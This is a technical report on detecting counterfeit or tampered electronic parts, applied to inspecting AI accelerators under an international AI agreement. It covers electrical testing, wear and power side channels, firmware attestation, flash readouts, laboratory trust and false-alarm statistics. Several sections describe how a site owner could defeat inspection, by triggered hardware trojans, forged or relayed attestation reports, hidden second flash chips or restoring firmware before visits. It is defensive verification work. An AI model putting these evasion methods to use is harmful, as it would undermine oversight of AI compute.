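Electrical tests show how a chip behaves, which images of its structure do not. A laboratory applies voltages and signals to the part's contacts and compares the response with the datasheet or with a known authentic part. For an accelerator, an inspector would also need to know which firmware it runs and whether it holds the cryptographic keys its manufacturer gave it. The counterfeit standards cover electrical tests in detail but barely cover firmware or keys.

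### The levels of electrical testing

The electrical supplement is SAE International's *AS6171/7 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Electrical Test Methods* (2016), which SAE reaffirmed in June 2022. The user and the laboratory choose one of its several levels of testing according to the risk. The last column of the table below gives typical examples.

| Test | What the laboratory does | What it can expose |
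|---|---|---|
| Curve trace | Sweeps the voltage between two contacts and plots the current | Broken wires, static damage, sometimes a different die |
| Direct-current parameters | Measures leakage, supply current and output voltages | Factory rejects, damaged recycled chips |
| Timing and switching | Measures how quickly the outputs respond | A slow version sold as a fast one |
| Functional test | Applies inputs and checks the outputs | Dead chips and wrong circuits |
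| Tests over temperature | Repeats the measurements at the rated limits | Commercial-grade chips sold as military-grade |
| Burn-in | Runs the chip hot for many hours, then retests it | Rejects and worn chips that are close to failing |

The supplement also covers temperature cycling, thermal shock for passive parts such as capacitors, and leak tests for sealed packages.

A functional test can be as simple as checking a logic chip's outputs against a table of correct answers. EE World, a trade publication, describes this as faster and cheaper than destructive tests, but warns that it misses working chips that are slightly out of tolerance. Some older chip families also come in several speeds, and equipment to test speed is very expensive. A laboratory that checks only function could therefore pass a slow chip marked with a fast chip's part number.

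The minimum under AS6171 is a direct-current test at 25°C. ACT recommends electrical testing for finding dies salvaged from old packages, because the new package can look perfect. But a working commercial-grade chip with a military label would probably pass a test at 25°C. Testing at −55°C and 125°C might expose it, though many commercial-grade chips work at those temperatures too, because manufacturers leave a margin. Such a chip passes every test even though no one has guaranteed it for military use.

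Little of this equipment would be useful on a mounted accelerator. Its processor package has thousands of contacts on its underside, and the manufacturer keeps the detailed test programs secret. The inspector could instead run a known computing job on the whole module and compare its results, speed and power use with those of a reference unit. This should expose a weaker model labeled as a stronger one, but not altered firmware that detects the test job and behaves normally during the test.

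### Why a trigger defeats these tests

A tampered chip can behave normally until it receives a trigger, such as a particular value on its inputs. It might then leak data, disable a security check or wear out early. Azarian says that such a chip must be able to pass all the usual manufacturing tests, and that typical functional and fault testing is not useful against it.

If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester that tries 100 million random numbers a second for a full day has about a one in two million chance of hitting it. Trying every possible number would take about 5,800 years. A designer could make the search even harder by requiring several numbers in the right order.

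The more demanding electrical tests don't help much. Heating the chip or running it for longer stresses the circuit more but doesn't supply the trigger. The hidden circuit also draws almost no current until it is triggered, so the direct-current measurements stay within their limits.

### Detecting wear

Recycled chips are a more promising target because transistors change with use. Electric charge gradually becomes trapped in their insulating layers, and the transistors switch more slowly. These changes may be measurable long before the chip stops working.

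*Degradation Assessment of Microelectronic Devices Using Side-Channel Power Modulation Analysis* (Richman, 2026) reports a test of this on 20 simple logic chips of one type. Four stayed at room temperature as controls. The other 16 spent up to 1,014 hours at 125°C with a supply voltage of 12.7 volts, above their absolute maximum of 7 volts. Richman removed the chips for testing after 46, 136, 297, 520 and 1,014 hours.

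Every chip gave the correct logical outputs at every stage. Curve traces were hardly better at distinguishing the stages, because the curves for different stages overlapped. Even the control chips' curves shifted during the study, probably because of an environmental factor such as temperature.

Richman also measured a side channel, an unintended signal that carries information about the inside of a chip. The instrument applied a rapidly alternating voltage to each chip's power contact and recorded the frequencies in the response. At one voltage setting, software sorted 96.7% of the measurements into the correct stage. All the mistakes put chips with 520 hours of stress in the 1,014-hour group, so the software never confused a stressed chip with a fresh one. A separate statistical model estimated the hours of stress from the power measurements with a typical error of 57 hours, compared with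 175 hours from the curve traces.

These results are good, but they come from 16 stressed chips of a single simple design. The sorting was less accurate at other voltages. With general-purpose bench equipment, the same kind of analysis sorted only 57.5% of the measurements correctly, although choosing different features raised this to 100%. The voltage used to stress the chips was also much higher than any they would experience in normal equipment, so 46 hours of it can't be converted into months of use on an old circuit board.

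Wear also slows circuits. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) compares two groups of signal paths in the same circuit, since some paths slow down more than others. The difference in delay was close to zero in a new circuit. In one benchmark circuit, it roughly tripled between the first and twelfth months of aging. The method gave the right answer for that circuit and another at all 13 ages tested, from new to a year old.

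*Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) describes a test that sends radio-frequency signals into microcontrollers and measures how much comes back. In certain frequency bands, the readings from aged chips fell outside the normal range for genuine ones, and longer aging produced larger differences. However, the experiment had only one aged chip from each product family, so it shows that aging can change the signal but not how often the test would miss a used chip. The researchers would also need to choose the frequency bands in advance and try them on new samples.

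A manufacturer can make used chips easier to detect by building in an age sensor. One design uses a ring oscillator, a loop of circuits that switches at a steady rate and slows as its transistors wear. *Silicon Dating* (2020) reports that such sensors can identify used chips with more than 99% accuracy within a month of moderate use. But the paper also reports that no systems were known to include one, and nobody can add a sensor to the obsolete chips that counterfeiters prefer.

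Wear could help an inspector check accelerators that the owner declares as spares, though it is not evidence of wrongdoing in a data center, where accelerators are supposed to be busy. If 500 accelerators have supposedly spent a year in storage, signs of heavy use would need an explanation. Future accelerators could include an age sensor for this check, which would take up little chip area, but the inspector would have to trust the sensor and the circuit that reports its reading.

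### Power and radio signatures

The same measurements can separate chips of different origin. Richman cites a study for the Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, that evaluated three commercial or government systems for detecting counterfeits from their power signatures. The systems' overall accuracy was 97%, and the one from Sandia National Laboratories scored 100%. The parts tested included logic gates, amplifiers, voltage regulators and a programmable chip.

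*Power Spectrum Analysis-Based Counterfeit Screening* (Richman, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) compared a dedicated instrument with ordinary bench equipment on three sets of logic gates that performed the same function. The dedicated instrument sorted the gates perfectly at all three voltages tested. The bench equipment did worse, and its results differed between the two teams that used it. Two of the five authors work for Chiplytics, which makes the dedicated instrument, but the University of Maryland team also tested it independently.

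These methods can be too sensitive. Researchers have used them to tell apart genuine chips with different date codes, so a new production batch might look suspect just because the factory had adjusted its process. An inspector would need reference units from the same batch, or a measurement of each accelerator taken the day it arrived.

Standards for these methods are still some way off. A 2022 roadmap from SAE International included AS6171/14, a supplement on radiated electromagnetic emissions, but Das's status list of April 2026 does not include it. *Counterfeit IC Detection Using RF Excited Signals and AI-assisted Classification* (Chuang, Lai and Griffith, 2025) describes a system based on reflected radio signals that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is developing. The system is meant to be low-cost and quick to deploy, and to intercept a high proportion of counterfeits.

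Small alterations to an accelerator would be very hard to detect from its power use. A hidden circuit of 10,000 transistors would be about one eight-millionth of an 80-billion-transistor die, and the power use of genuine dies typically varies by several percent. Altered firmware might be easier to notice because it can change what the whole chip does. Richman notes that power fingerprinting began as a way to check the integrity of software. An inspector could record an accelerator's power use during startup and compare it with that of a reference unit running the same firmware. The effect of changing a few instructions could still be too small to distinguish from noise, so it makes more sense to examine the firmware itself.

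### Firmware in the counterfeit standards

American defense rules have at times defined "electronic part" to include embedded software or firmware, as in a definition quoted by Laliberte. Under that wording, a genuine chip with swapped firmware could arguably count as a counterfeit.

The testing standard requires much less. According to PJLA's checklist, the laboratory's report on a programmable part must state whether the part arrived blank or programmed. A laboratory could meet that requirement without finding out what the program does.

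The proposed checksum test would go further by comparing the checksum of the chip's memory with that of the correct program. If the checksum is just the sum of the bytes, someone can alter the program and then adjust a few unused bytes until the total matches. A cryptographic hash prevents this, because nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.

Azarian suggested in 2022 that the checksum test might become part of the electrical supplement. The latest ballot on the supplement in Das's list reaffirmed it in June 2022, so the test has probably not been added. The committee's other proposal is digital content assurance. It would be useful where no reference program exists if it examined what the code does, because a hash can show that two files differ but not whether either is safe.

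### The Trusted Computing Group's argument

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for hardware security, wants buyers to rely less on inspection. Stremlau argues in *From Compliance Checklists to Cryptographic Evidence*, an abstract for the June 2026 counterfeit symposium, that counterfeiting now includes altered firmware and false device identities. Stremlau writes that paperwork, audits and periodic inspections often miss sophisticated digital tampering because they give only "limited, point-in-time visibility", and proposes that devices instead produce cryptographic evidence of their identity and firmware throughout their working lives.

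SMTA/CALCE's program listed Stremlau, who works for Nvidia, as speaking for the group on June 23. The session list on CALCE's *Counterfeit Symposium 2026* (2026) does not include the talk, so it may not have taken place. The group and Nvidia both have an interest in the argument, since the group promotes its own standards and Nvidia sells accelerators.

Timing still matters for AI chips because an owner can rewrite firmware in minutes. If inspectors announce a visit a week ahead, the owner can restore the original firmware before they arrive and replace it again after they leave. A physical inspection on the day would find nothing wrong. This would be much harder to do if inspectors could request a signed report from every accelerator at random times.

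### How an accelerator proves its identity and firmware

Designs differ between manufacturers, but attestation generally follows these steps.

1. **The factory gives the chip a key.** The chip stores or generates a private key that should never leave it. The manufacturer records the matching public key and signs a certificate stating that this key belongs to a genuine accelerator, often with its serial number.
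2. **The chip measures its firmware as it starts.** Permanent code in the silicon runs first. It computes a hash of the first piece of firmware and records the hash before running that piece, which then does the same to the next. This process is called measured boot.
3. **The inspector sends a challenge.** This is a fresh random number, which prevents the owner from replaying an old report.
4. **The chip signs a report.** The report contains the random number and the recorded measurements, and the chip signs it with its private key or with another key that the private key vouches for.
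5. **The inspector checks the report.** The inspector verifies the signature and the certificate, makes sure that the manufacturer has not revoked the key, and compares the measurements with the manufacturer's reference values for approved firmware.

The record in step 2 has to be one that later firmware can't rewrite. A common method is to keep a running value that software can add to but never reset while the chip is on. If $F_i$ is the $i$-th piece of firmware and $H$ is the hash function, the running value after that piece is

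$$M_i = H\big(M_{i-1}\,\|\,H(F_i)\big),$$

where $\|$ means joining two values end to end. Suppose someone alters the second of three pieces. The first piece, which is still genuine, records the altered hash before the second one runs, so $M_2$ and $M_3$ both come out wrong. The altered firmware can add further values, but finding one that brings the total back to the expected number would mean reversing the hash function.

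Stremlau's *Leveraging Supply Chain Trust with TCG Standards and Principles*, an abstract for an earlier symposium, names several TCG technologies for this work. A TPM is a security component that stores measurements and signs reports for a whole computer. DICE, which suits smaller devices, derives a device's keys from a built-in secret and the hash of the first firmware it runs, so altering that firmware changes the keys. A RIM is a signed list of the manufacturer's reference values.

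Attestation is much better evidence of identity than a serial number on a sticker. Even an exact copy of the circuit would fail attestation unless its maker had also obtained a genuine private key or a certificate from the manufacturer.

### What attestation assumes

The procedure depends on the private key staying private. Scher and Thiergart, whose proposals for verifying AI agreements include chips that report their own location, consider protecting this key the main security problem. Someone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, or could program an ordinary computer to imitate the accelerator and sign a perfect report about firmware it isn't running. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

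The inspector also has to trust the manufacturer, which issues the certificates and the reference values. The manufacturer could certify an altered chip or approve firmware with a hidden function, and the report would still look correct. A company buying parts may accept this risk, but it would be much harder for a government to accept if the manufacturer were based in a rival country.

Even an accurate report describes only the firmware that the chip loaded at startup, and an attacker might exploit a flaw in that firmware afterwards. An old version can be authentic and still contain a known flaw, so the reference list should include only versions that the agreement allows. The report may also cover only the accelerator. The server's network cards and management controller have their own firmware, and each needs a separate check.

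A genuine report can also come from the wrong machine. Suppose an inspector standing in front of an altered accelerator sends it a challenge through the owner's network. The owner's software could forward the challenge to an unaltered accelerator in another building and return that accelerator's answer. The certificate would be valid and the measurements correct. Checking the serial number helps only if the inspector can confirm that the number in the certificate belongs to the accelerator in the rack.

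To prevent this, the inspector could disconnect the server from the network and send the challenge through a direct cable. Another simple check would be to switch off one accelerator and confirm that its reports stop, though both checks require someone in the building.

### Reading the firmware directly

An inspector can avoid trusting the accelerator's own report by reading its flash memory. The inspector shuts down the server, removes the module and attaches a reader to the flash chip's contacts. If the surrounding circuit interferes, a technician may have to desolder the chip. The reader copies the whole memory, and the inspector compares the copy with a reference image from the manufacturer. At 10 million bits per second, copying 32 megabytes takes less than half a minute, so nearly all the time goes into reaching the chip and reinstalling the module.

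The two files will rarely match completely. Flash memory may also hold a serial number, calibration values, settings and error logs, which differ between genuine units. The manufacturer would have to say which regions can vary and what they should contain. Ignoring those regions would leave an obvious place to hide code. If each accelerator encrypts its firmware with its own key, a direct comparison won't work without the manufacturer's help.

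A readout of the flash memory doesn't depend on the accelerator's private key, but it does assume that the inspector reads the same firmware that the accelerator starts from. An owner could add a second flash chip with altered firmware and leave the original in place for inspectors to read. A specially made flash chip could also give one set of contents to the accelerator and another to the reader. Visual inspection and X-rays would help detect an added chip, and desoldering a few flash chips for closer examination would help detect a specially made one.

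Flash memory doesn't necessarily contain all the firmware. On some accelerators, the server loads part of it from disk at startup, so the inspector would also need the server's copy and some evidence that the server had been using that copy. The permanent startup code is inside the processor die, where a flash reader can't reach it.

The table shows how the two checks would deal with several ways of cheating.

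| What the owner does | Attestation | Direct readout |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the flash memory | Detects it if the key and startup code are sound | Detects it |
| Restores the original firmware before a visit | Can detect the earlier change if requests come at random times | Misses it |
| Extracts the key and imitates the report | Misses it | Detects altered flash memory |
| Forwards the challenge to a genuine unit | Misses it without a direct connection | Detects altered flash memory |
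| Starts from a hidden second flash chip | Should detect the altered firmware | Misses it unless the inspector finds the chip |
| Uses approved firmware with a hidden function | Misses it | Misses it without analysis of the code |

### Using both checks on the same accelerator

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published attacks that broke some attestation schemes when the attacker had physical access to the hardware, as a data center's owner does. An inspector therefore needs physical evidence that nobody has opened or modified the accelerator before relying heavily on its signed report. Inspectors still need attestation because physical inspection can't show what happened between visits and is too slow to cover every unit.

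A practical inspection could begin with a signed report from every accelerator at the site. The inspector would then draw a random sample, connect directly to each sampled unit and request another report. After shutting the unit down, the inspector would examine the board and read its flash memory. The hash of the firmware in the flash should match the measurement in the report. If it doesn't, either the accelerator started from different firmware or the report is false, and the inspector has reason to investigate without knowing which.

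Suppose the owner of 5,000 accelerators has altered 100 of them and can forge their reports, so all 5,000 pass the remote check. Directly examining a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered unit, assuming the examination never misses one. If the owner has altered only five, the chance falls to about 14%, so attestation has to be secure enough that forging even a few reports is difficult.

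Better hardware could reduce the need to take modules apart. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They estimate that one version could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. The inspector would then examine both the enclosure and the signed report, and would need to know how reliably the enclosure responds to a skilled attempt to open it.

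## Ruling on a suspect part and trusting the laboratory

Under AS6171, when a test finds a sanded surface or the wrong die, the laboratory decides what the finding means and its customer decides what to do with the rest of the lot.

### What happens after a finding

Under AS6171's zero-acceptance plan, one suspect part in the sample stops testing, and the customer can reject the lot or pay for more evidence. If testing resumes, under PJLA's checklist the customer decides whether to enlarge the sample or test every part in the lot.

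Rejecting the lot is easiest when another seller has the part. A repair depot that has found the last 60 of an obsolete chip may prefer to test them all instead, using only tests that leave the chips usable.

A parts buyer can halt at little expense because the parts are still in their boxes. Shutting down 10,000 working accelerators over one alarm would be very expensive, and the alarm might be false. An inspector could instead seal the suspect unit and let the others run. But an owner who learned of the finding could quickly restore the original firmware on any other altered units. The inspector should therefore draw the larger sample and collect a signed report from every accelerator before telling the owner what the first test found.

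The Pentagon's contract inspectors already have a similar rule. Under the Defense Contract Management Agency's *Counterfeit Mitigation* (2015), staff who suspect a counterfeit must first contact an internal integrity center, which advises them whether and when to tell the contractor.

### How much evidence is enough

One conclusive sign can be enough to rule against a part. PJLA's examples are a package with no die and a package with a completely different die. Several weaker signs may still be inconclusive. The laboratory rules against the parts when it is reasonably confident that they are more likely than not to be counterfeit or suspect.

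The U.S. Navy's *Counterfeit Materiel Process Guidebook* (2017) sorts signs into three grades. A minor sign, such as a chipped package, may come from rough handling. A moderate sign gives definite cause for suspicion, and a major sign indicates a strong risk that someone has modified the part. The Navy reports a part as suspect if it has any of these combinations:

- one major and one moderate sign
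- three moderate signs
- two moderate and two minor signs

Minor signs alone never reach the threshold, however many there are. This is sensible for obsolete parts, which have often spent years in storage and passed through several owners. A major sign alone doesn't reach it either, so on this point the Navy's rule requires more evidence than AS6171, under which the wrong die can be enough.

Federal contracts use a lower standard of proof. *252.246-7007 Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023) defines a suspect part as one for which credible evidence provides "reasonable doubt" that it is authentic.

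Organizations have applied very different standards for reporting a part as counterfeit. *Counterfeit Parts*, a 2016 review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes one contractor that reported a part at any sign of counterfeiting. A Navy center used a points system that took between a week and a month. The Defense Logistics Agency waited for a criminal investigation to confirm the fraud, which could take five to seven years. GAO recommended a standard process, perhaps with tiers showing how far the assessment of a part had progressed.

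Tiered standards of evidence would suit an AI agreement. A forbidden training run might take only months, so waiting years for certainty would defeat the purpose of inspecting. Reasonable doubt could justify sealing an accelerator and testing it further, while accusing a government of a violation should require much stronger evidence.

### Fault, fraud and the manufacturer's word

A laboratory also has to distinguish fraud from poor quality. A broken wire in one chip, for example, may be only a manufacturing fault. If the laboratory decides the problem is poor quality, PJLA's checklist requires it to give its reasons in the report.

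Tests can't show whether the seller misrepresented a part knowingly. SAE International states that AS6171 does not legally determine whether there was fraud. The independent laboratory in GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) would use no stronger term than "suspect counterfeit." Curtiss-Wright normally calls a part "counterfeit" only if its manufacturer has said so in writing.

The Navy considers the manufacturer's conclusion the best single piece of evidence. The manufacturer knows which dies and markings it has used, including changes not recorded in the datasheet. But some manufacturers no longer exist or won't help, and one that does may have an interest in discrediting parts sold outside its authorized channels.

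Many findings on accelerators would also have innocent explanations.

| Finding | Possible innocent explanation | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh solder near the flash memory | A repair | Repair records and the memory's contents |
| An unapproved firmware version | A missed or mistaken update | Update logs and the versions on other units |
| A few changed bits in the firmware | Worn memory | Whether the change does anything useful |
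| A failed attestation | An expired certificate or a hardware fault | A second request over a direct cable |
| Working code that the manufacturer never issued | Very few | A second readout by another team |

The last finding is most like finding the wrong die in a package. Even then, the owner might not be responsible, since a supplier or an intruder could have installed the code. The inspectors should therefore report how the unit differs from the reference and let the parties decide whether the owner broke the agreement.

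### What a pass means

If the laboratory finds too little evidence to call the parts suspect, it reports that they passed the required tests and that those tests found no evidence of counterfeiting. It does not certify the parts as authentic. A lot that passed only visual inspection and radiography could still consist of clones.

AS6171 requires the laboratory's report to give the coverage score and list the defects that the tests covered poorly or not at all. If the laboratory suspects a kind of counterfeiting that the ordered tests can't detect, it must say so. It must also report every test it performed, so a customer can't have a bad result left out.

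A report on accelerators should do the same. It might say that 150 units showed no sign of altered boards or firmware, and that the inspectors did not check the processor die for changes. Without the second statement, a government could present the result as proof that the whole site was clean.

### Quarantine and reporting

Suspect parts must not go back on the market. The laboratory separates and labels them, and the defense contract clause forbids returning them to the seller unless they are found to be authentic. Returning them for a refund would help the buyer, but the seller could then offer them to someone else.

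The Navy goes further and impounds everything from the same lot and date code, including parts already installed in equipment. It also looks into earlier purchases from the same supplier. Nobody may destroy the parts without approval, because investigators may need them as evidence.

The next step is to warn other buyers, which contractors and agencies do by sharing reports of bad parts through the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP). The federal clause *52.246-26 Reporting Nonconforming Items* (2024) requires a contractor to report a suspect part there within 60 days, unless the part is under criminal investigation and the investigators have not approved a report. Under defense contracts, a contractor is protected from civil liability for reporting if it made a reasonable effort to check the facts.

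These duties remain after a recent rewrite of the procurement rules. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, in effect since February 2026, still requires contractors to have procedures for reporting and quarantining suspect parts. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 46 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025) also keeps the section on reporting nonconforming items.

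Reporting has been patchy, though. GAO counted 526 reports of suspect counterfeits in GIDEP for fiscal years 2011 to 2015, while ERAI's private database received more than 4,000 over about the same period. ERAI and agency officials attributed the difference largely to ERAI's acceptance of anonymous reports. Some contractors feared that a supplier would sue them, despite the legal protection. Agencies had also restricted 29 of their own 43 reports to government readers, so the companies buying the parts couldn't see them.

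Members of an AI agreement would need a similar system, because a method of tampering found at one site might be in use at others. But cheating owners would also learn from a detailed warning what inspectors can detect. A reasonable compromise would be to send the details to inspectors at once and give member governments a shorter version.

### Making the laboratory trustworthy

Curtiss-Wright requires its outside laboratories to be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. PJLA's assessors use checklists for both ISO/IEC 17025 and AS6171, so they examine the laboratory's general management as well as its work on counterfeits.

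The laboratory must show that it can identify known counterfeit parts with each method it uses. It can do this through proficiency tests or comparisons with other laboratories. Staff who need certification must pass examinations, and at least half of the samples in a practical test of interpretation must be ones the laboratory has not used in training. Inspectors also have their near vision tested every year.

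A document called a test traveler lists the tests and records who completed each one and when. The laboratory keeps its reports and data, including the original images, for at least ten years so that another analyst can check its conclusions. The Navy wants reports to include enough photographs for a reader to reach the same conclusion independently, especially when the laboratory considers the parts authentic.

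Accreditation shows that a laboratory can do the work, but two accredited laboratories may still disagree about a part. Accreditation also doesn't remove conflicts of interest. Under Curtiss-Wright's procedure, the broker or its testing facility supplies the report, so the laboratory's customer may be the company selling the parts.

Governments that distrust each other would need stronger safeguards. They could send units to two laboratories, one chosen by each side, under code numbers that conceal where the units came from. Some would be accelerators known to be authentic, and others would be accelerators that a separate team had altered. How often a laboratory missed the altered units or flagged the authentic ones would reveal its error rate or its bias.

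### Reference units and custody

A manufacturer based in one of the countries under the agreement might not judge doubtful units fairly. It could clear an altered unit to protect an owner in its own country, or deny making a genuine one to embarrass a rival.

The parties could reduce this risk by collecting the references before any dispute. Inspectors from both sides would pick accelerators at random from the manufacturer's stock and store them under joint seal. The manufacturer would also deposit a copy and a hash of each firmware version on the day of its release, so that it couldn't later change its account of that version.

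The inspectors also have to show that the unit in the laboratory is the one that came out of the rack. An accelerator could go through these steps:

1. Both sides photograph the unit in its rack and record its serial number and signed report.
2. The inspectors copy the firmware, and each side keeps a copy with the same hash.
3. Both sides seal the unit in a container and sign the traveler.
4. At the laboratory, both sides check the seals and compare the unit with the photographs before anyone begins testing.
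5. The laboratory finishes every nondestructive test before asking for permission to open the package.

If a seal arrives broken, the physical evidence is compromised, but the firmware copies from the second step are still usable. The parties should agree in advance that a broken seal leads to a new inspection. Otherwise, either side could avoid an unwelcome result by breaking a seal.

### Trade secrets and the owner's reply

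Under AS6171, whoever buys the tests owns the report. That would be a problem for accelerators, because the report could contain images of the manufacturer's circuits or details of the owner's work. The federal reporting clause keeps trade secrets out of GIDEP reports. An AI inspectorate could likewise keep the full record in a jointly controlled archive and give the parties only the findings.

Model weights are easier to protect than circuit designs. An accelerator's stacked memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a unit sent to a laboratory should contain no weights unless someone has stored them in its flash memory. The owner might still worry that the inspectors' instruments record more than they should. To address this, the inspectors could bring two identical instruments and let the owner choose one to take apart while the inspectors use the other.

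According to Baker, inspectors verify nuclear agreements without seeing much of the valuable research behind centrifuges and missiles, but it is unclear whether AI inspections could protect secrets equally well.

The rules for counterfeit parts conflict on whether a supplier may respond when its parts are suspect. The Navy forbids staff to contact the supplier about suspect parts, which helps protect an investigation. Curtiss-Wright tells the supplier what it found and lets the supplier test a sample. If they can't agree on the sample size, the default is fewer than ten parts or half of each suspect lot.

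An accelerator's owner should have a right of reply, because a wrong accusation could end the agreement. The owner could produce repair records, ask the manufacturer to explain a difference or request a test by a second laboratory. Each reply should have a deadline, and the unit should stay sealed throughout so that the owner cannot repair it, scrap it or put it back into use.

### How many false alarms an agreement could bear

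Suppose an inspector tests 300 accelerators at an honest site, and the test wrongly flags 1% of genuine units. The expected number of false alarms is 300 × 0.01 = 3. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

If a single alarm counted as a violation, this honest owner would fail 19 inspections out of 20. For the owner's chance of failing to drop to 5%, the test could wrongly flag only about one genuine unit in 5,800. Showing that the rate is this low would also be difficult, because inspectors would have to test about 17,500 genuine units without a false alarm to be 95% confident of it.

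The agreement could instead tolerate a few alarms. The honest site would exceed a limit of six alarms only about 3% of the time. But if the owner had altered 1% of the accelerators and the test caught every altered unit in the sample, the site would stay within the limit about 60% of the time.

A better approach is to follow each alarm with a different test. If the second test also has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance that any of the 300 genuine units fails both is about 3%. However, some altered units will pass the second test. If each test independently detects 90% of altered units, the two together confirm only 81%.

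Errors in different tests may not be independent. A legitimate repair could cause a false alarm in both a visual inspection and an X-ray, so if the visual inspection finds fresh solder, a firmware readout would be a better second test than an X-ray.

If an agreement involved 100 such inspections a year, all at honest sites, the first test would raise about 300 false alarms a year. An independent second test would reduce these to three, and a third with the same error rate would reduce them to about one every 33 years. The agreement could probably withstand a few laboratory investigations a year, and hundreds of first alarms if inspectors resolved them on site as routine work. It could withstand very few false public accusations, so no one should make an accusation public until a unit has failed all three tests and its owner has had a chance to reply.

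## What is known about how often inspection catches counterfeits

A laboratory can also pass a counterfeit by mistake. The figures people quote for how often inspection catches counterfeits measure different things.

| Figure | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Target confidence in a standard | 65% for moderate-risk parts under AS6171 | What a set of tests should achieve, largely according to experts' ratings |
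| Accuracy in a study | 9 of 11 laboratories recognized a counterfeit | Performance on parts that the organizers chose |
| Share of counterfeits caught in trade | No published figure | How well inspection protects buyers |

Nobody appears to have published the share of counterfeits that inspection catches. Calculating it would require knowing how many counterfeits inspectors had passed, and a counterfeit that passes usually goes into equipment as a genuine part. In 2022, Azarian called for unbiased data on how effective tests are on counterfeits of varying types and workmanship. The evidence so far covers only a few of these kinds.

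### Sixteen undercover purchases

In 2011, GAO investigators invented a company, with fictitious employees and a website, and used it to join two online trading platforms for electronic parts. They made 16 purchases: seven of obsolete or rare parts used in weapons, five of real part numbers with date codes later than the manufacturer's last production run, and four of part numbers that had never existed. For each one, they chose from the cheapest offers and took the first seller who gave enough information to complete the purchase. All 16 purchases came from China, from 13 sellers.

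None of the 16 parts was legitimate. GAO didn't test the four with invented part numbers because no authentic version existed. SMT Corp., a private laboratory, tested the other 12 and judged them all suspect.

| Test | Purchases tested | Purchases that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 12 | 12 |
| Electron microscopy of the surface | 12 | 10 |
| Opening the package | 12 | 9 |
| X-ray fluorescence | 12 | 6 |
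| Ordinary solvents and scraping | 6 | 4 |
| Dynasolve | 4 | 3 |
| Radiography | 12 | 3 |
| Package dimensions | 12 | 1 |
| Solderability | 12 | 1 |

Visual inspection succeeded in all 12 cases, but that result is consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 74%. GAO warned against generalizing from its purchases. The fakes were probably crude because they came from the cheapest sellers. GAO also does not mention sending the laboratory any authentic parts, and without them, a laboratory that called every part suspect would have had the same perfect score.

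The five purchases with impossible date codes partly solve this problem, because the manufacturers' production records showed that the dates were false, independently of the laboratory's tests. All five failed visual inspection. Only one failed radiography, and two passed when the laboratory opened them, so a buyer who relied on either test alone would have accepted some of the fakes.

### Laboratories that examined known parts

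A fairer test is to send laboratories both authentic and counterfeit parts without saying which is which. *On The Limits of Test in Assuring the Integrity of Products* (Cohen and Lee, 2014) describes a comparison in which 11 laboratories each received one counterfeit and one authentic part. One laboratory passed the counterfeit, two called the authentic part counterfeit, and another couldn't reach a conclusion.

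Cohen and Lee give a detection rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 28%. These figures fit the results only if the undecided laboratory counts as wrong about both parts. Without that laboratory, the rates are 90% and 20%. The uncertainty is large either way, because nine detections out of 11 are consistent with a true detection rate from about 48% to 98%. Each laboratory tested only two parts, so the results also can't be used to compare detection of crude and careful counterfeits.

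Foster (2022), of the Defense Logistics Agency, summarizes several comparisons of this kind. Error rates typically exceeded 10% and reached as much as 64%. These figures include both missed counterfeits and false alarms, so they don't give a detection rate. Laboratories differed widely in how well they detected counterfeits, and their accuracy was linked to staff turnover, presumably because experienced inspectors had left. Each laboratory received its own feedback, and performance improved from year to year.

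Foster also warns that a laboratory's real performance can differ greatly from the coverage that AS6171 predicts. The score assumes that the laboratory runs each test well and interprets the result correctly.

With funding from the Defense Microelectronics Activity, CALCE and SMT Corp. ran a larger blind study that ended in December 2020. Richman (2022) reports that the study used 11 types of part. Five of them, including remarked, recycled and cloned parts, went to laboratories for testing under AS6171. The laboratories recorded which of the standard's 69 defects they saw with each test.

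Richman concluded that the standard's methods work on remarked, recycled and cloned parts as long as laboratories follow them. Visual inspection did particularly well on every type of part. However, the laboratories reported substantially different defects, which is a problem for the coverage score because it uses a single confidence figure for each test and defect, regardless of the laboratory.

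In 2025, nine years after AS6171 first appeared, Richman and colleagues described their results as the first collection of quantitative data on counterfeit testing. Blind trials exist, but no public one seems large enough to give a reliable detection rate for each type of counterfeit. None seems to have included AI accelerators.

### Counts of reported counterfeits

There are many more reports of counterfeits than trials of inspection. The best-known count of counterfeits comes from the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012). According to the U.S. Navy's *Counterfeit Basics and Trends* (2020), the committee's staff asked the largest defense contractors and test laboratories for two years of data on suspect parts.

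AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012) reports that the answers to the inquiry contained about 1,800 cases from 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. The inquiry's staff traced about 100 of the cases through the supply chain, and some 70% of those led to China. Live Science's *These US Weapons Suspected of Counterfeit Parts* notes that the count covered only one part of the military's supply chain.

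In ABC News' *Senate Homes in on China's Role in Counterfeit Parts* (2011), John McCain, the committee's senior Republican, asks how many counterfeits got through if a million were caught. The committee couldn't tell, because its inquiry counted only parts that someone had already recognized as suspect.

An earlier Commerce Department survey of 387 companies and defense organizations had the same limitation. *Counterfeit Military Parts?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that 39% of them had encountered counterfeits and that incidents rose from 3,868 in 2005 to 9,356 in 2008. The rise could reflect more counterfeits or more people looking for them, and an incident could involve one part or a thousand. Zulueta (2013), in *Implementation of AS5553A and how AS6081 can help*, notes that most of the organizations kept no records of counterfeit incidents, so the true number could have been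 quite different.

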